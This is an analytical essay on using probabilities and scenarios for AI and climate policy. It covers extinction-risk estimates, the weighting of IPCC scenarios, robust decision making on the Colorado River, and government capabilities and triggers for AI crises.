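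That leaves *subjective* estimates, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of superforecasters put it so close to zero that it could not be seen on a graph. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records can't show which group is right, because a habit of exaggerating tiny risks would not show up in them. They imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, identifying the better forecaster would take about a hundred million questions under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

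Those numbers are far too high because they come from giving the two forecasters different questions, so that luck in the questions outweighs the difference in skill. If both answered the same questions, most of that luck would cancel out, and on the order of 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. A direct test of calibration needs far fewer. If the second forecaster gave a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none happened, an observer could reject her figure at the usual 5% significance level. Language models could answer 100,000 questions, though no human panel would. Their answers would still concern other rare events, so the lack of a reference class remains the stronger objection.

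Narayanan and Kapoor also gave reasons to expect estimates of extinction risk to be inflated. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside possible biases that would lower the estimates, because they held that whoever proposes restrictions bears the burden of proof. They advised anyone who used the estimates to prefer the superforecasters to the AI experts. The experts' forecasts of AI progress have since proved less wrong than the superforecasters', though this is weak evidence about extinction risk.

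Narayanan and Kapoor's critique quickly drew replies. *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy* (2024), from the podcast Doom Debates, accused them of misunderstanding basic Bayesian reasoning. This accusation largely misses the point, because a coherent belief can still be a poor justification for a law. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at Metaculus argued that probabilities for such events can be useful for policy. One benefit is accountability, since people can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor had already accepted this for milestones such as benchmark scores and economic effects, and the Metaculus argument does not extend it to extinction.

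A reader's comment beneath the essay is harder to answer. The essay rejects restrictions on AI development as unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk", and recommends policies that help even if the risk is negligible. The reader asked how anyone could know that restrictions would increase the risk if nobody can estimate it, and whether policies should also have to work if the risk is high. Saying that a restriction would probably raise the risk is itself a probability judgment, with no better reference class than the ones the essay rejects. The same authors' later essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), developed the positive side of their view and recommended resilience, meaning measures that help society withstand and recover from many kinds of harm. Resilience requires less agreement about extinction, but a government still has to decide how much to spend on it.

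Another reader noted that a government can't learn from a probability of doom what its own policy would change. The baseline for an asteroid is to do nothing, but AI has no such baseline because companies work on controlling their systems as part of making products that sell.

How much the unreliability matters depends on the decision. A doctoral researcher quoted in a newsletter by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed starting with thresholds, arguing that people care about the probability of doom only because it affects what they would do. If a safety measure is justified at any risk above 0.1%, both the experts' median of 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% support it. If a ban on development is justified only above 2%, the experts' median supports it and the superforecasters' does not, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right that neither number is a sufficient basis for the decision.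 People who agree on a number may still respond to it differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her own estimate was only 15%.

### Single narratives and weighted sets

The critics often treat forecasting as one activity, but their objections apply differently to a single narrative, such as AI 2027, than to a weighted set of scenarios, such as the economists' three, weighted at 39%, 47% and 14%.

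| Objection | Single narrative | Weighted set |
|---|---|---|
| One path can't represent a wide range of outcomes | Applies fully | Applies only within each scenario |
| Vivid detail makes a future seem more likely | Applies fully | Applies less if the scenarios are broad |
| The author's weights are unstated | Applies | Does not apply |
| The numbers have no frequency or theory behind them | Applies only if the author claims the story is likely | Applies fully |
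| Adding a scenario lowers the weights on the others | Does not apply | Applies |
| The process may change | Applies | Applies |
| Important outcomes may be missing | Applies | Applies, though an "other" category helps |
| The chance of an event leaves out the size of the loss | Applies if the story gives one size | Applies unless each scenario has a range of losses |

Planners can do most about the last objection. Under each scenario, they can ask for the probability of losses above $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion, which gives the rough shape of the tail of the loss distribution. Missing outcomes are the hardest problem, with or without probability weights, because a ministry can't test its plans against a future that nobody has put in the set.

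## Scenario sets without weights in climate policy and central banking

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for the world's governments, has published scenarios without probabilities since 1990, and others have repeatedly added their own probabilities. The Bank of England published probabilities for almost thirty years, until an outside reviewer advised it to use scenarios instead.

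### Forty futures and no favourite

The IPCC's first report used four simple emissions scenarios, one for business as usual and three in which policy cut emissions. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers produced a new set in 2000. They wrote storylines about how the world might develop, and modellers used six computer models to turn these into 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100. None of the scenarios included policies to limit climate change, and the researchers wrote that there was "no single most likely" one.

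Climate models run on these scenarios gave warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100. The top of the previous range had been 3.5°C, so readers wanted to know how likely 5.8°C was, but the IPCC could not tell them. It did assign probabilities to other judgments. Guidance for its 2001 report equated "very low confidence" with a probability of 0 to 5%, and "medium confidence" with 33 to 67%.

The dispute reached *Nature* in May 2001, when Schneider (2001) argued in *What is 'dangerous' climate change?* that combating global warming required first assessing its likelihood. According to the IPCC (2007), Schneider, a climatologist, feared that users would otherwise pick scenarios arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. Some scenarios, such as those that combined fast population growth with fast growth in income per person, looked much less likely than others.

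Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who helped write the scenarios, replied in July in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which was likeliest. They argued that people change course in response to what they expect, so social futures are not random events like throws of a die. The IPCC report's lead authors agreed unanimously that no method of assigning probabilities to a 100-year forecast was well enough accepted to pass the panel's review.

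The two sides were partly answering different questions. Grubler and Nakicenovic had a good case that nobody could derive objective probabilities for emissions in 2100. Schneider argued about what readers would do without such probabilities, a claim that later events could test.

Other researchers looked for a middle way. Suraje Dessai and Mike Hulme argued in 2004 that any exact path has almost no chance of coming true, but that people can judge one cluster of similar paths more likely than another. In *Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (2008), van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues estimated probabilities within each IPCC storyline. Their estimates give the likely range of emissions if a storyline comes true, but not the probability of the storyline itself.

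### How users filled the gap

On 20 July 2001, Wigley and Raper published *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. The IPCC had given no likelihoods, so they assumed that 35 of its scenarios were equally likely. They combined each scenario with 25 values for the climate's sensitivity to greenhouse gases and five values for each of three other unknowns, which took 35 × 25 × 5³ = 109,375 runs of a simple climate model. They estimated a 90% chance of warming between 1.7 and 4.9°C, and only a 0.6% chance of more than 5.8°C.

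Equal weighting gives the most total probability to whichever kind of future the modellers wrote about most. If they had added ten more coal-heavy scenarios, the calculated chance of high warming would have risen even though nothing in the world had changed. Wigley and Raper conceded that the assumption of equal weights needed more investigation. Another team, using different methods, put the 90% range for warming at 1.1 to 4.5°C, so readers had two probability estimates, neither from the people who knew the scenarios best.

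Users also picked single scenarios. The IPCC's 2014 report used a new set of pathways, named after how much extra energy the atmosphere would trap. The highest, RCP8.5, reaches 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, and many studies treated it as business as usual. Even Schneider, in *The worst-case scenario* (2009), had described the most fossil-intensive scenario of the older set as business as usual.

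In *Nature* in 2020, the climate researchers Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters objected to presenting RCP8.5 as the likely outcome without further climate action. The scenario was meant to explore an unlikely, high-risk future, and it would require roughly a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100. It led to about 5°C of warming, whereas they thought the policies of the time pointed to about 3°C. A study could properly use RCP8.5 to test whether a sea wall would survive severe warming, but not to predict the floods that would happen without further action.

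A stated probability, even a rough one such as "below 10%", would have made this mistake harder to make. Readers may also have carried over the label "business as usual" from the IPCC's 1990 set, which applied it to a high-emission scenario.

The designers of the scenarios for the next round of climate-model experiments have since lowered the top of the range, because they no longer consider emissions as high as those in RCP8.5 plausible. They still attach no probabilities to the scenarios, although dropping a pathway as implausible is a judgment about its probability. Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2026), in *Climate scenarios with probabilities via maximum entropy and indirect elicitation*, also consider it improbable that as much energy will be trapped as in RCP8.5, but would keep that level for studies of extreme risks. Lower emissions could still trap that much energy if land and oceans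 absorb less carbon than expected. In the 2001 projections, accounting for uncertainty about this absorption raised the highest carbon dioxide concentration for 2100 from 970 to 1,260 parts per million under the same emissions scenarios.

### Asking experts to compare

Researchers can add weights to an existing set by asking experts. Emily Ho and colleagues (2019) divided possible carbon dioxide emissions in 2100 into ranges and had experts compare the ranges two at a time, once for a business-as-usual world and once for a world with climate policy.

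Comparisons like these are enough to produce a full set of probabilities. If an expert thinks the middle of three ranges is twice as likely as the low one and four times as likely as the high one, the weights must be 29% for low, 57% for middle and 14% for high. If she also compares low with high, she should call the low range twice as likely, so her answer shows whether her judgments are consistent.

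The experts considered some ranges more likely than others, but they disagreed widely. *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019) cites the study as evidence that there is no consensus on future emissions. A planner who wants weights could therefore average the experts' answers, but the result would not be a settled scientific estimate.

### Weights from the price of carbon

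Rebonato, Melin and Zhang (2025), in *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios*, inferred scenario weights from the price governments put on carbon. They reasoned that the main unknown is how fast governments will cut emissions, and that the carbon price gives some indication of this.

Rebonato and colleagues' first method starts with economists' advice. A 2023 survey by the economist Richard Tol collected 5,905 estimates, from 207 papers, of the *social cost of carbon*, the damage done by emitting one more tonne. Some were absurd, and the highest, $110 million a tonne, implied a carbon tax far larger than the world economy. The method gives full weight only to positive estimates whose implied tax is no more than the world spends on health care. The weight falls gradually above that level, reaching zero where the tax would equal world output. The remaining estimates averaged about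 $157 per tonne of carbon, in 2010 dollars.

Governments charge much less for carbon emissions than economists recommend. Traded permits cost about $30 to $50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and permit schemes cover only about a fifth of emissions. Allowing for some growth in coverage, the researchers put the effective price at $50 to $70 per tonne of carbon, and also tested $30. Their stated inputs give nearer $35 to $47, so the $50 to $70 range assumes stronger policy. The researchers then shifted the distribution of estimates so that its average matched the effective price. In one version they multiplied every estimate by the same factor. With a target of $70, an estimate of $157 became $70 and one of $500 became $223.

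The second method replaces the economists with *maximum entropy*, which means choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits the known facts. With three scenarios and no other information, each gets a weight of one third. If the scenarios score 1, 2 and 3 for speed and their weighted average has to be 1.5, the weights are about 62%, 27% and 12%. Choosing any other weights with that average would require a further assumption.

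For carbon prices, the researchers fixed the upper limit and the average. The maximum-entropy distribution for a price s is then

φ(s) = K e^(−λs),

where K makes the probabilities add up to 1 and λ sets how quickly they fall. If the average is $70 and the limit is far above it, λ is about 1/70. The chance of a price above $240 is then e^(−240/70), or about 3%.

The researchers converted carbon prices into speeds of emissions cuts by running a model of the economy and climate under many assumptions about growth, damage and how much people value the future. Higher prices consistently went with faster cuts. Up to $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the speed per year was about 0.000428 times the price. At $250, 70% of the economy would be free of carbon within ten years. The average of $70 per tonne of carbon is only about $19 per tonne of carbon dioxide. That gives a speed of about 0.008 a year,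 which is about a fourteenth as fast.

Finally, they took 20 equally likely speeds of emissions cuts from each distribution, simulated economic growth and warming at each speed with a range of climate models, and averaged the results. This again applies the law of total probability, with speeds in place of scenarios.

The estimated chance of keeping warming in 2100 to 1.5°C is at most a few per cent, and the chance of exceeding 3°C is 35 to 40%. Rebonato's *Why we need climate scenario probabilities and how to get them* gives a median of about 2.7°C and an average of about 2.95°C. The full 2025 report gives a median of about 2.75°C in its summary but 2.9 to 3.0°C in its results, and the 2026 journal version gives 2.8 to 2.9°C. These differences are small for a forecast about 2100, but they affect the estimated risk of exceeding 3°C, which would be 50% if the median were 3.0°C.

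The close agreement between the researchers' two methods, which they find reassuring, is weaker support than it looks because both methods use the same imposed average price, the same conversion and the same climate models. That average price rests on the assumption that the gap between economists' advice and government action, which has lasted some forty years, will continue. It may well continue, but the assumption is close to a forecast that policy will not change. The researchers hope that publishing the probabilities will help to prove them wrong.

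Raising the assumed price changes the cooler outcomes much more than the hotter ones. Even without the correction for politics, the economists' distribution has a median of 2.8°C, and its 95th percentile is only about a tenth of a degree lower than with the correction. The warning about very high temperatures therefore depends less on the doubtful assumptions about politics than the pessimism about 1.5°C does.

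### Seven scenarios get their weights

Rebonato and colleagues also put weights on seven scenarios from the forecasting company Oxford Economics. They adjusted their model to behave like the company's and looked for weights that would reproduce its averages for output, emissions and temperature, and how these move together.

| Scenario | Carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 (billion tonnes) | Speed of cuts (per year) | Weight |
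|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Catastrophe | 53.5 | 0.0001 | 57.5% |
| Climate Distress | 44.1 | 0.012 | 35.0% |
| Baseline | 32.8 | 0.028 | 5.0% |
| Net Zero | 1.1 | 0.065 | 1.0% |
| Net Zero Transformation | 0.3 | 0.061 | 1.0% |
| Delayed Transition | −0.3 | 0.055 | 0.4% |
| Low Demand | 10.9 | 0.080 | 0.1% |

These weights are hard to accept. The Baseline scenario, which assumes that current policies and trends continue, gets 5%, while a scenario with almost no further effort gets more than half. The weighted average has emissions rising from about 39 billion tonnes in 2025 to 48 billion in 2050. One likely reason for these weights is that a permit price leaves out much of what cuts emissions, including subsidies, fuel standards and the falling cost of solar power.

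Another reason is that the seven scenarios fall into a slow group and a fast group, with little between them. The researchers say that intermediate scenarios would have taken some of the weight from the two worst. The 57.5% given to "Climate Catastrophe" therefore reflects both the climate and the company's choice of scenarios.

The set also has no scenario in which slow economic growth keeps temperatures low, and adding weights to the existing scenarios would not fill that gap. In each scenario, three underlying patterns explained more than 99% of the variation across 17 economic and financial variables, so the seven scenarios may cover fewer distinct possibilities than they appear to.

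### The Bank of England goes the other way

The Bank of England began publishing *fan charts* in 1996. These show a forecast, such as one for inflation, as coloured bands that widen further into the future. The darkest band should contain the outcome 30% of the time, and the whole fan should contain it 90% of the time.

After inflation rose above 11% in 2022, the Bank of England commissioned a review from Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. He reported in April 2024 that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks had done about as badly. He recommended dropping the fan charts. He thought they had weak conceptual foundations, conveyed little that the Bank could not say more directly, and attracted little public attention. He wanted the Bank to publish alternative scenarios beside its central forecast, to show what might go wrong and how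 the Bank would respond. In May 2025 the Bank published two scenarios. In one, weak demand brought inflation down faster, and in the other, wage and price setting kept it high for longer.

This advice suits the Bank, which controls interest rates, better than it suits a company that still needs a probability to decide how much to borrow. Without fan charts, people also lose a forecast they can check against outcomes, but the loss is limited because the 28 years from 1996 to 2024 contain only nine separate three-year periods. A perfectly calibrated 90% fan should miss about once in nine periods. Nine outcomes are enough to detect gross overconfidence but not much else.

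The two formats can also be combined. *Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (2025) starts with a full probability forecast and a scenario that gives only a few numbers, such as average inflation. It uses *entropic tilting* to find the distribution that matches those numbers while staying as close as possible to the original forecast. If the inflation forecast is a bell curve centred on 2% with a standard deviation of one point, and the scenario has average inflation of 4%, the tilted forecast is the same curve centred on 4%. This method gives a range of outcomes within the scenario but does not give the scenario itself a weight. Rebonato and colleagues used the same principle in another version of their shift from economists' carbon prices to actual ones.

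### What carries over to AI

Readers of AI scenarios will probably behave like readers of climate scenarios. Some will assume that each of the five British scenarios for 2030 has a 20% chance, and others will take the most dramatic one as the forecast. The Government Office for Science could reduce both errors by saying which scenarios it regards as stress tests, even if it gave no probabilities. It would also help to estimate probabilities within each scenario, as van Vuuren and colleagues did for emissions, because a ministry could use them without accepting anyone's estimate of how likely each scenario is.

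The methods for producing the numbers transfer less well to AI. For a given level of emissions, physics narrows the range of possible warming. Wigley and Raper found that uncertainty about emissions and about the climate's sensitivity mattered about equally, so researchers could study half of the problem with physical models and temperature records. Venmans and Carr (2022) point out that even these models describe a world that has never existed, and that social science has no equivalent to the laws of physics. Forecasters can extrapolate AI test scores from computing power, but they have no comparable model of what a given score implies for employment or the risk of an attack.

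AI also has no equivalent of the carbon price, a single number that summarizes policy. Without one, maximum entropy can give almost any answer, depending on the scale. Suppose a planner knows only that by 2030 AI will complete software tasks up to some length between 4 and 400 hours. If she spreads the probability evenly over hours, the chance that this length exceeds 200 hours is 51%. If she spreads it evenly over doublings, which is how researchers usually plot this trend, the chance is 15%. Climate researchers face the same choice of scale, but the observed carbon price limits how much it matters.

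The shorter horizon is the one clear advantage AI scenarios have over climate scenarios. Most people who wrote or criticised the IPCC's scenarios in 2000 will not be working in 2100, whereas anyone who puts weights on a set of AI scenarios for 2030 can expect to see the outcome. But a set with a shorter horizon also goes out of date sooner. Climate researchers took years to correct the common reading of RCP8.5, and they had time to because emissions change by a few per cent a year. In the month the OECD's paper appeared, AI had already passed the level that the paper's slowest scenario gave for software in 2030. AI scenarios therefore need a date for revision as well as a date for judging them.

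## Deciding when the probabilities are weak

A ministry has to choose its AI policies before anyone can say how probable each scenario is. Weak probability estimates may still be good enough, because many decisions would be the same across a wide range of probabilities.

### The threshold test

Suppose a safeguard costs 1 and averts a loss of 10 if AI progress is rapid, but does nothing otherwise. If rapid progress has probability p, the safeguard saves 10p on average, so it is worth buying when p is above 10%. More generally,

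threshold = cost of the safeguard / loss it averts.

A safeguard that averts a loss of only 6 has a threshold of about 17%.

The economists surveyed in 2025–26 gave rapid progress a 14% chance, and LEAP's experts expected it to get 23% of their panel's votes. Suppose one adviser takes 14% as the probability of rapid progress and another takes 23%.

| Loss averted | Threshold | Adviser who says 14% | Adviser who says 23% |
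|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Buy | Buy |
| 6 | 17% | Don't buy | Buy |
| 3 | 33% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

The advisers disagree about whether to buy the safeguard only if it would avert a loss of between about 4.3 and 7.1 times its cost. Even then, the stakes are modest. If the loss is 6 times the cost, buying the safeguard wastes 0.16 times its cost on average when the true probability is 14%, and going without it forgoes a net benefit of 0.38 times its cost on average when the true probability is 23%. A minister who trusts the advisers equally should buy it. Finding out which of them is right would be worth only 0.08 times the safeguard's cost to her, so she shouldn't pay 0.1 times its cost for a study.

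A small benefit in the other scenarios can end the advisers' disagreement. Backup systems for hospitals, for example, also help against ordinary cyberattacks. If the safeguard averts losses of 6 under rapid progress and 0.5 otherwise, the threshold falls from 17% to 9%, and both advisers would buy it.

The test requires an estimate of the loss averted, which may be as uncertain as the probability. Doubling that estimate halves the probability threshold. The estimate must include only losses that the safeguard itself would prevent, and the difference between conditional forecasts for two scenarios doesn't measure those losses.

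Governments already use thresholds of this kind. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) note in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks that are more than two years away or have less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in a year. The median LEAP expert gives a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 if progress is slow, which is roughly 18 in 100,000 a year. Even if that estimate were ten times too high, the risk would still exceed the likelihood threshold.

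### Three policies and three rules

A planner comparing several policies also has to choose a decision rule. Suppose a ministry can wait, prepare by paying for monitoring and emergency response, or restrict powerful AI systems now. The table gives invented total costs in billions of pounds, including the cost of each policy and the damage it fails to prevent.

| Policy | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress |
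|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 2 | 18 |
| Prepare | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Restrict | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The planner could use the economists' weights of 39%, 47% and 14% and pick the policy with the lowest expected cost. Alternatively, she could use *minimax regret*. A policy's regret in a scenario is how much more it costs than the cheapest policy for that scenario, and she would pick the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

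In 1989 the decision theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out axioms for a third rule, which uses a set of probabilities, called an imprecise probability, instead of a single one. The planner calculates each policy's expected cost under the weights in the set that are least favourable to it, then picks the policy with the lowest result. Suppose she accepts any weight from 5% to 40% on rapid progress, and divides the rest between slow and moderate progress in the economists' proportions.

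| Policy | Expected cost | Largest regret | Highest expected cost over the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | **3.5** | 12 | 7.9 |
| Prepare | 3.7 | **5** | 5.9 |
| Restrict | 5.5 | 6 | **5.7** |

Each rule picks a different policy. Waiting has the lowest expected cost because its one terrible outcome has only a 14% weight. Minimax regret doesn't use the weights, and it selects preparing, which is never more than £5 billion worse than the best choice. The rule that uses a range of weights compares the policies by their highest expected cost within that range. All three policies reach that cost when rapid progress has a 40% chance, so the rule picks the same policy as someone who minimises expected cost and believes the chance is 40%.

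Whoever sets the top of the range can therefore decide the policy. If the range stopped at 25%, the highest expected costs would be 5.3 for waiting, 4.7 for preparing and 5.6 for restricting, so the planner would choose preparing. The planner may do better to report the probabilities at which the best option changes. Waiting has the lowest expected cost if the chance of rapid progress is below about 17%, preparing does if it is between about 17% and 37%, and restricting does if it is higher. A minister can then judge whether the chance is above 17%, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

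Sometimes ranking scenarios by likelihood is enough to make a decision. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), which uses British energy scenarios, lets a planner say only that an extreme scenario is less likely than a core one. Suppose the ministry's planner will say only that rapid progress is no more likely than either slow or moderate progress. The probability of rapid progress then can't exceed one third. Under that ranking, the highest expected costs are 6.7 for waiting, 5.3 for preparing and 6.0 for restricting, so she can choose to prepare without stating any probabilities.

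Adding a policy that minimax regret rejects can change which of the other policies it selects. Suppose a total ban would cost £12 billion under slow or moderate progress and £3 billion under rapid progress. Its largest regret is £12 billion, so the rule rejects it. But the ban is now the best policy under rapid progress, which raises the largest regret for preparing from £5 billion to £8 billion and leaves the figure for restricting at £6 billion. The rule then switches from preparing to restricting. Choosing by expected cost, or by the worst case over a range of weights, avoids this problem.

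Allowing for errors in probabilities can also lower average performance. *Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) compared decisions that treated estimated probabilities as exact with decisions that allowed for errors in them. Treating the estimates as exact did best on average when every possible set of true probabilities counted equally. A moderate allowance for error, 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1, gave the best worst-case result. A ministry that could recover from a bad outcome might prefer the better average, but one facing a loss it could not survive has reason to accept a lower average for a better worst case.

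### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

Real decisions involve more than three scenarios, and the parties may not agree on any table of costs. Robert Lempert and other RAND researchers developed *robust decision making* for such cases. The method starts with a plan and looks for the futures in which the plan fails. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, says it aims to improve decisions rather than predictions.

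One of its largest applications concerned the Colorado River, which supplies water and power to nearly 40 million people. In 2010 seven American states and the federal agency that manages the river with them began studying its water supply up to 2060. The analysis had five steps.

1. **Frame the decision.** The parties agreed on goals, options, uncertainties and a computer model to connect them. One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. The options included saving water on farms and in cities, reusing wastewater and removing salt from seawater.
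2. **Simulate many futures.** The analysts combined different patterns of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, making 23,508 futures. They ran the existing plan through all of them.
3. **Find out when the plan fails.** This step, *scenario discovery*, uses an algorithm to find a simple description of the futures in which a plan misses its goals. The lower part of the river was vulnerable if the flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long term and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot would cover an acre to a depth of one foot.)
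4. **Compare the trade-offs.** The analysts tested four packages of new measures. In futures with a declining supply, the two that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 billion to $7.5 billion a year. A package with more environmental measures protected it less well but cost $4.75 billion to $5.25 billion.
5. **Revise the plan and test it again.** The packages were adaptive, so each new project would start only when the level of Lake Mead or Lake Powell, or the river's flow over the previous five years, fell below a set point.

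Scenario discovery also showed that the lower river was vulnerable even in projections with slightly more rain and snow than in the past. All the projections were at least 2°F warmer than the past. Planners who watched only for a drop in rainfall could have missed the danger.

In a 2015 RAND dissertation, Bloom tested different trigger points for the adaptive plans. With triggers that started projects sooner, the plans missed the water goals in fewer futures, but their final cost was harder to predict. No plan did well in every future. Keeping the existing system led to high regret in dry futures, and building everything at once led to high regret in wet ones. The adaptive plans were more balanced, but still led to too little construction in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

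Bloom also found that if a severe decline in the river's flow had about a 30% chance, the measures in the study would probably not be enough, and the region would need bigger changes, such as new water markets. The analysis produced this threshold without starting from agreed probabilities. The states could now argue about whether the chance was above 30%, which is a narrower question than how the climate would change.

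### The hidden prior

Sceptics can object that the choice of futures implicitly assigns probabilities. Ranking plans by the share of futures in which they succeed weights every future equally, as Wigley and Raper weighted the IPCC's scenarios. Suppose a plan fails in 80% of futures based on climate models and 10% of futures based on the historical record. If the analysts include 100 of the first kind and 900 of the second, the plan fails in 17% of all futures. If they include 900 of the first and 100 of the second, it fails in 73%.

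Defenders can reply that scenario discovery depends much less on these proportions. A plan that fails when the flow drops below 15 million acre-feet fails however many dry futures the analysts include, and each party can judge for itself how likely such a flow is. Analysts can also rank plans under many different sets of probabilities. In an earlier RAND study of climate policy, which used 1,611 futures, the researchers used an algorithm to search for plausible futures that contradicted their conclusions and found none.

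The Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency in the Colorado study, addresses the objection openly in a later draft impact statement. It ranks options by the share of simulated futures in which they maintain a given performance, but says that the ranking only compares options and does not give their likelihood of success. This limit is sensible, but the order of the options could still change if the analysts included more futures of one kind, and the agency's answer also fails for futures that nobody simulated.

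That gap is more serious for AI, which has no equivalent of the Colorado analysts' detailed model of reservoirs and dams. Robust decision making can work with a cruder model, because the model only has to show what follows from each set of assumptions. An analyst could build a simple model of cybercrime and vary how quickly attackers and defenders adopt AI. She might learn which combinations would overwhelm the police, but only combinations of the factors she had thought to include.

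### Stress tests and triggers for AI

Government planners have so far proposed simpler methods for AI. The Government Office for Science wants departments to use its five scenarios for 2030 as a shared baseline. For each scenario, a policy team considers what it would mean for its area, looks for ways its policies would fail, and adapts those policies. The office also recommends using the scenarios for contingency planning and early warning.

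A stress test can reveal a weakness without any probabilities. If a retraining scheme could handle 50,000 people a year and would collapse under the job losses in the Transformation Economy scenario, officials need to know that, however likely the scenario is. To choose between expanding the scheme and spending the money on hospitals, they also need at least a threshold for how likely the scenario must be to justify the expansion.

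Sarma and colleagues, in RAND's 2026 review of AGI forecasting, advise governments to use forecasts to help structure scenarios rather than as point estimates to optimise around. They compare AGI to a crisis over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. The comparison helps in deciding which contingencies deserve a plan, but it helps less in deciding how much to spend on each, because defence planners with limited budgets also have to judge which wars are more likely.

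The RAND review separates investments that are useful whenever AGI arrives, such as technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems, from policies that make sense only if it arrives soon or only if it arrives late. It matches each type of policy to a different kind of evidence.

| Type of policy | Evidence that should guide it |
|---|---|
| Security and safety | What AI systems demonstrably can do, before their release |
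| Research and infrastructure | None in particular; support should continue whatever the forecasts |
| Jobs and training | Observed effects on employment, wages and productivity |

Sarma and colleagues also want concrete triggers that would make planners revise their assumptions, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without human help, or substantially automating more than 50% of AI research. But they warn elsewhere against treating indicators as "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one led to a dramatic change in policy. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads to a review instead of a fixed response, though officials could still explain the evidence away during that review.

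### Working out what a crisis would require

Mengesha and colleagues come closer to listing what a government should buy. They start from the premise that a government can work out what it would need in a crisis more easily than how likely the crisis is. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but Britain had not prepared for a virus that people without symptoms could spread.

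Mengesha and colleagues collected scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. In each class, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether someone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios to fit each of the eight combinations. They ended up with 28 or 29 scenarios (the paper gives both figures).

They then listed 65 government capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as cutting off an AI system that is already in use. For each capability in each scenario, a rater asks whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater also scores how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do to others. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings. One rule counts the scenarios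 in which a capability helps without causing severe harm, while another counts only those in which it would change the course of the crisis.

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 capabilities, each at most twice. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked highest under most rules. When only decisive capabilities counted, cutting off AI systems in use ranked first, at 32% of scenarios, and mobilising institutions qualified in only 4%. Responding to loss-of-control scenarios required up to 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, so a government with most of them might still fail. The gap between what a crisis required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 36% for cyberattacks.

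Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay this stable, a government could act before settling how much risk it will accept. But all the rules except the decisive one require the same minimum level of effectiveness, so some agreement was likely. The researchers also did the rating themselves and describe the results as illustrative. Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the exact scores, is to name a lead institution for each type of crisis and check now which contacts in AI companies and allied governments would take part in a response. Both steps require few resources, so they would pass almost any threshold test.

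Mengesha and colleagues give the scenarios no weights, but acknowledge that the make-up of the collection then acts as the weighting, so there is a hidden prior here too. An example of the risk is an American government list of emergency capabilities, for which 12 of the 15 underlying scenarios were about terrorism. When AI scenarios shared the same combination of features, Mengesha and colleagues chose the more severe one, which favours capabilities for extreme crises. Their method can be used to decide which capabilities a government should have, but not when to invest in them, so the triggers for investment must come from elsewhere.

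### Would the triggers work?

A trigger is useful only if someone can observe it. METR's tests become unreliable above 16 hours, so a government that wanted to know when AI can complete projects that take several weeks would first have to pay for longer tests.

The trigger for automated research is harder to define. In a laboratory where AI writes nearly all the code but people choose every experiment, managers could defend saying that either 90% or 10% of the research is automated. Only the laboratories have the data. Sarma and colleagues expect them to hesitate to share it, because it could help competitors or lead to regulation. They suggest an industry agreement or a government scheme for sharing it.

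AI companies already set triggers, promising extra safety measures if their systems develop certain dangerous abilities. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these triggers differ between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm that a system has met one. A company that must slow down if it reports meeting a trigger has a reason to interpret its results as falling short. Giving independent evaluators access to systems before release would make the triggers more credible.

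False alarms are often worth accepting. The ministry with three policies, from the earlier example, could wait but start preparing if AI completes most week-long software jobs by the end of 2027. If, as before, the chance of this is 10% under slow progress, 40% under moderate and 80% under rapid, about two in three alarms would be false because progress would not be rapid. Each false alarm would cost the ministry £1 billion or £2 billion, while preparing when progress is rapid would save £7 billion. The trigger would lower the expected cost from £3.5 billion to £2.9 billion.

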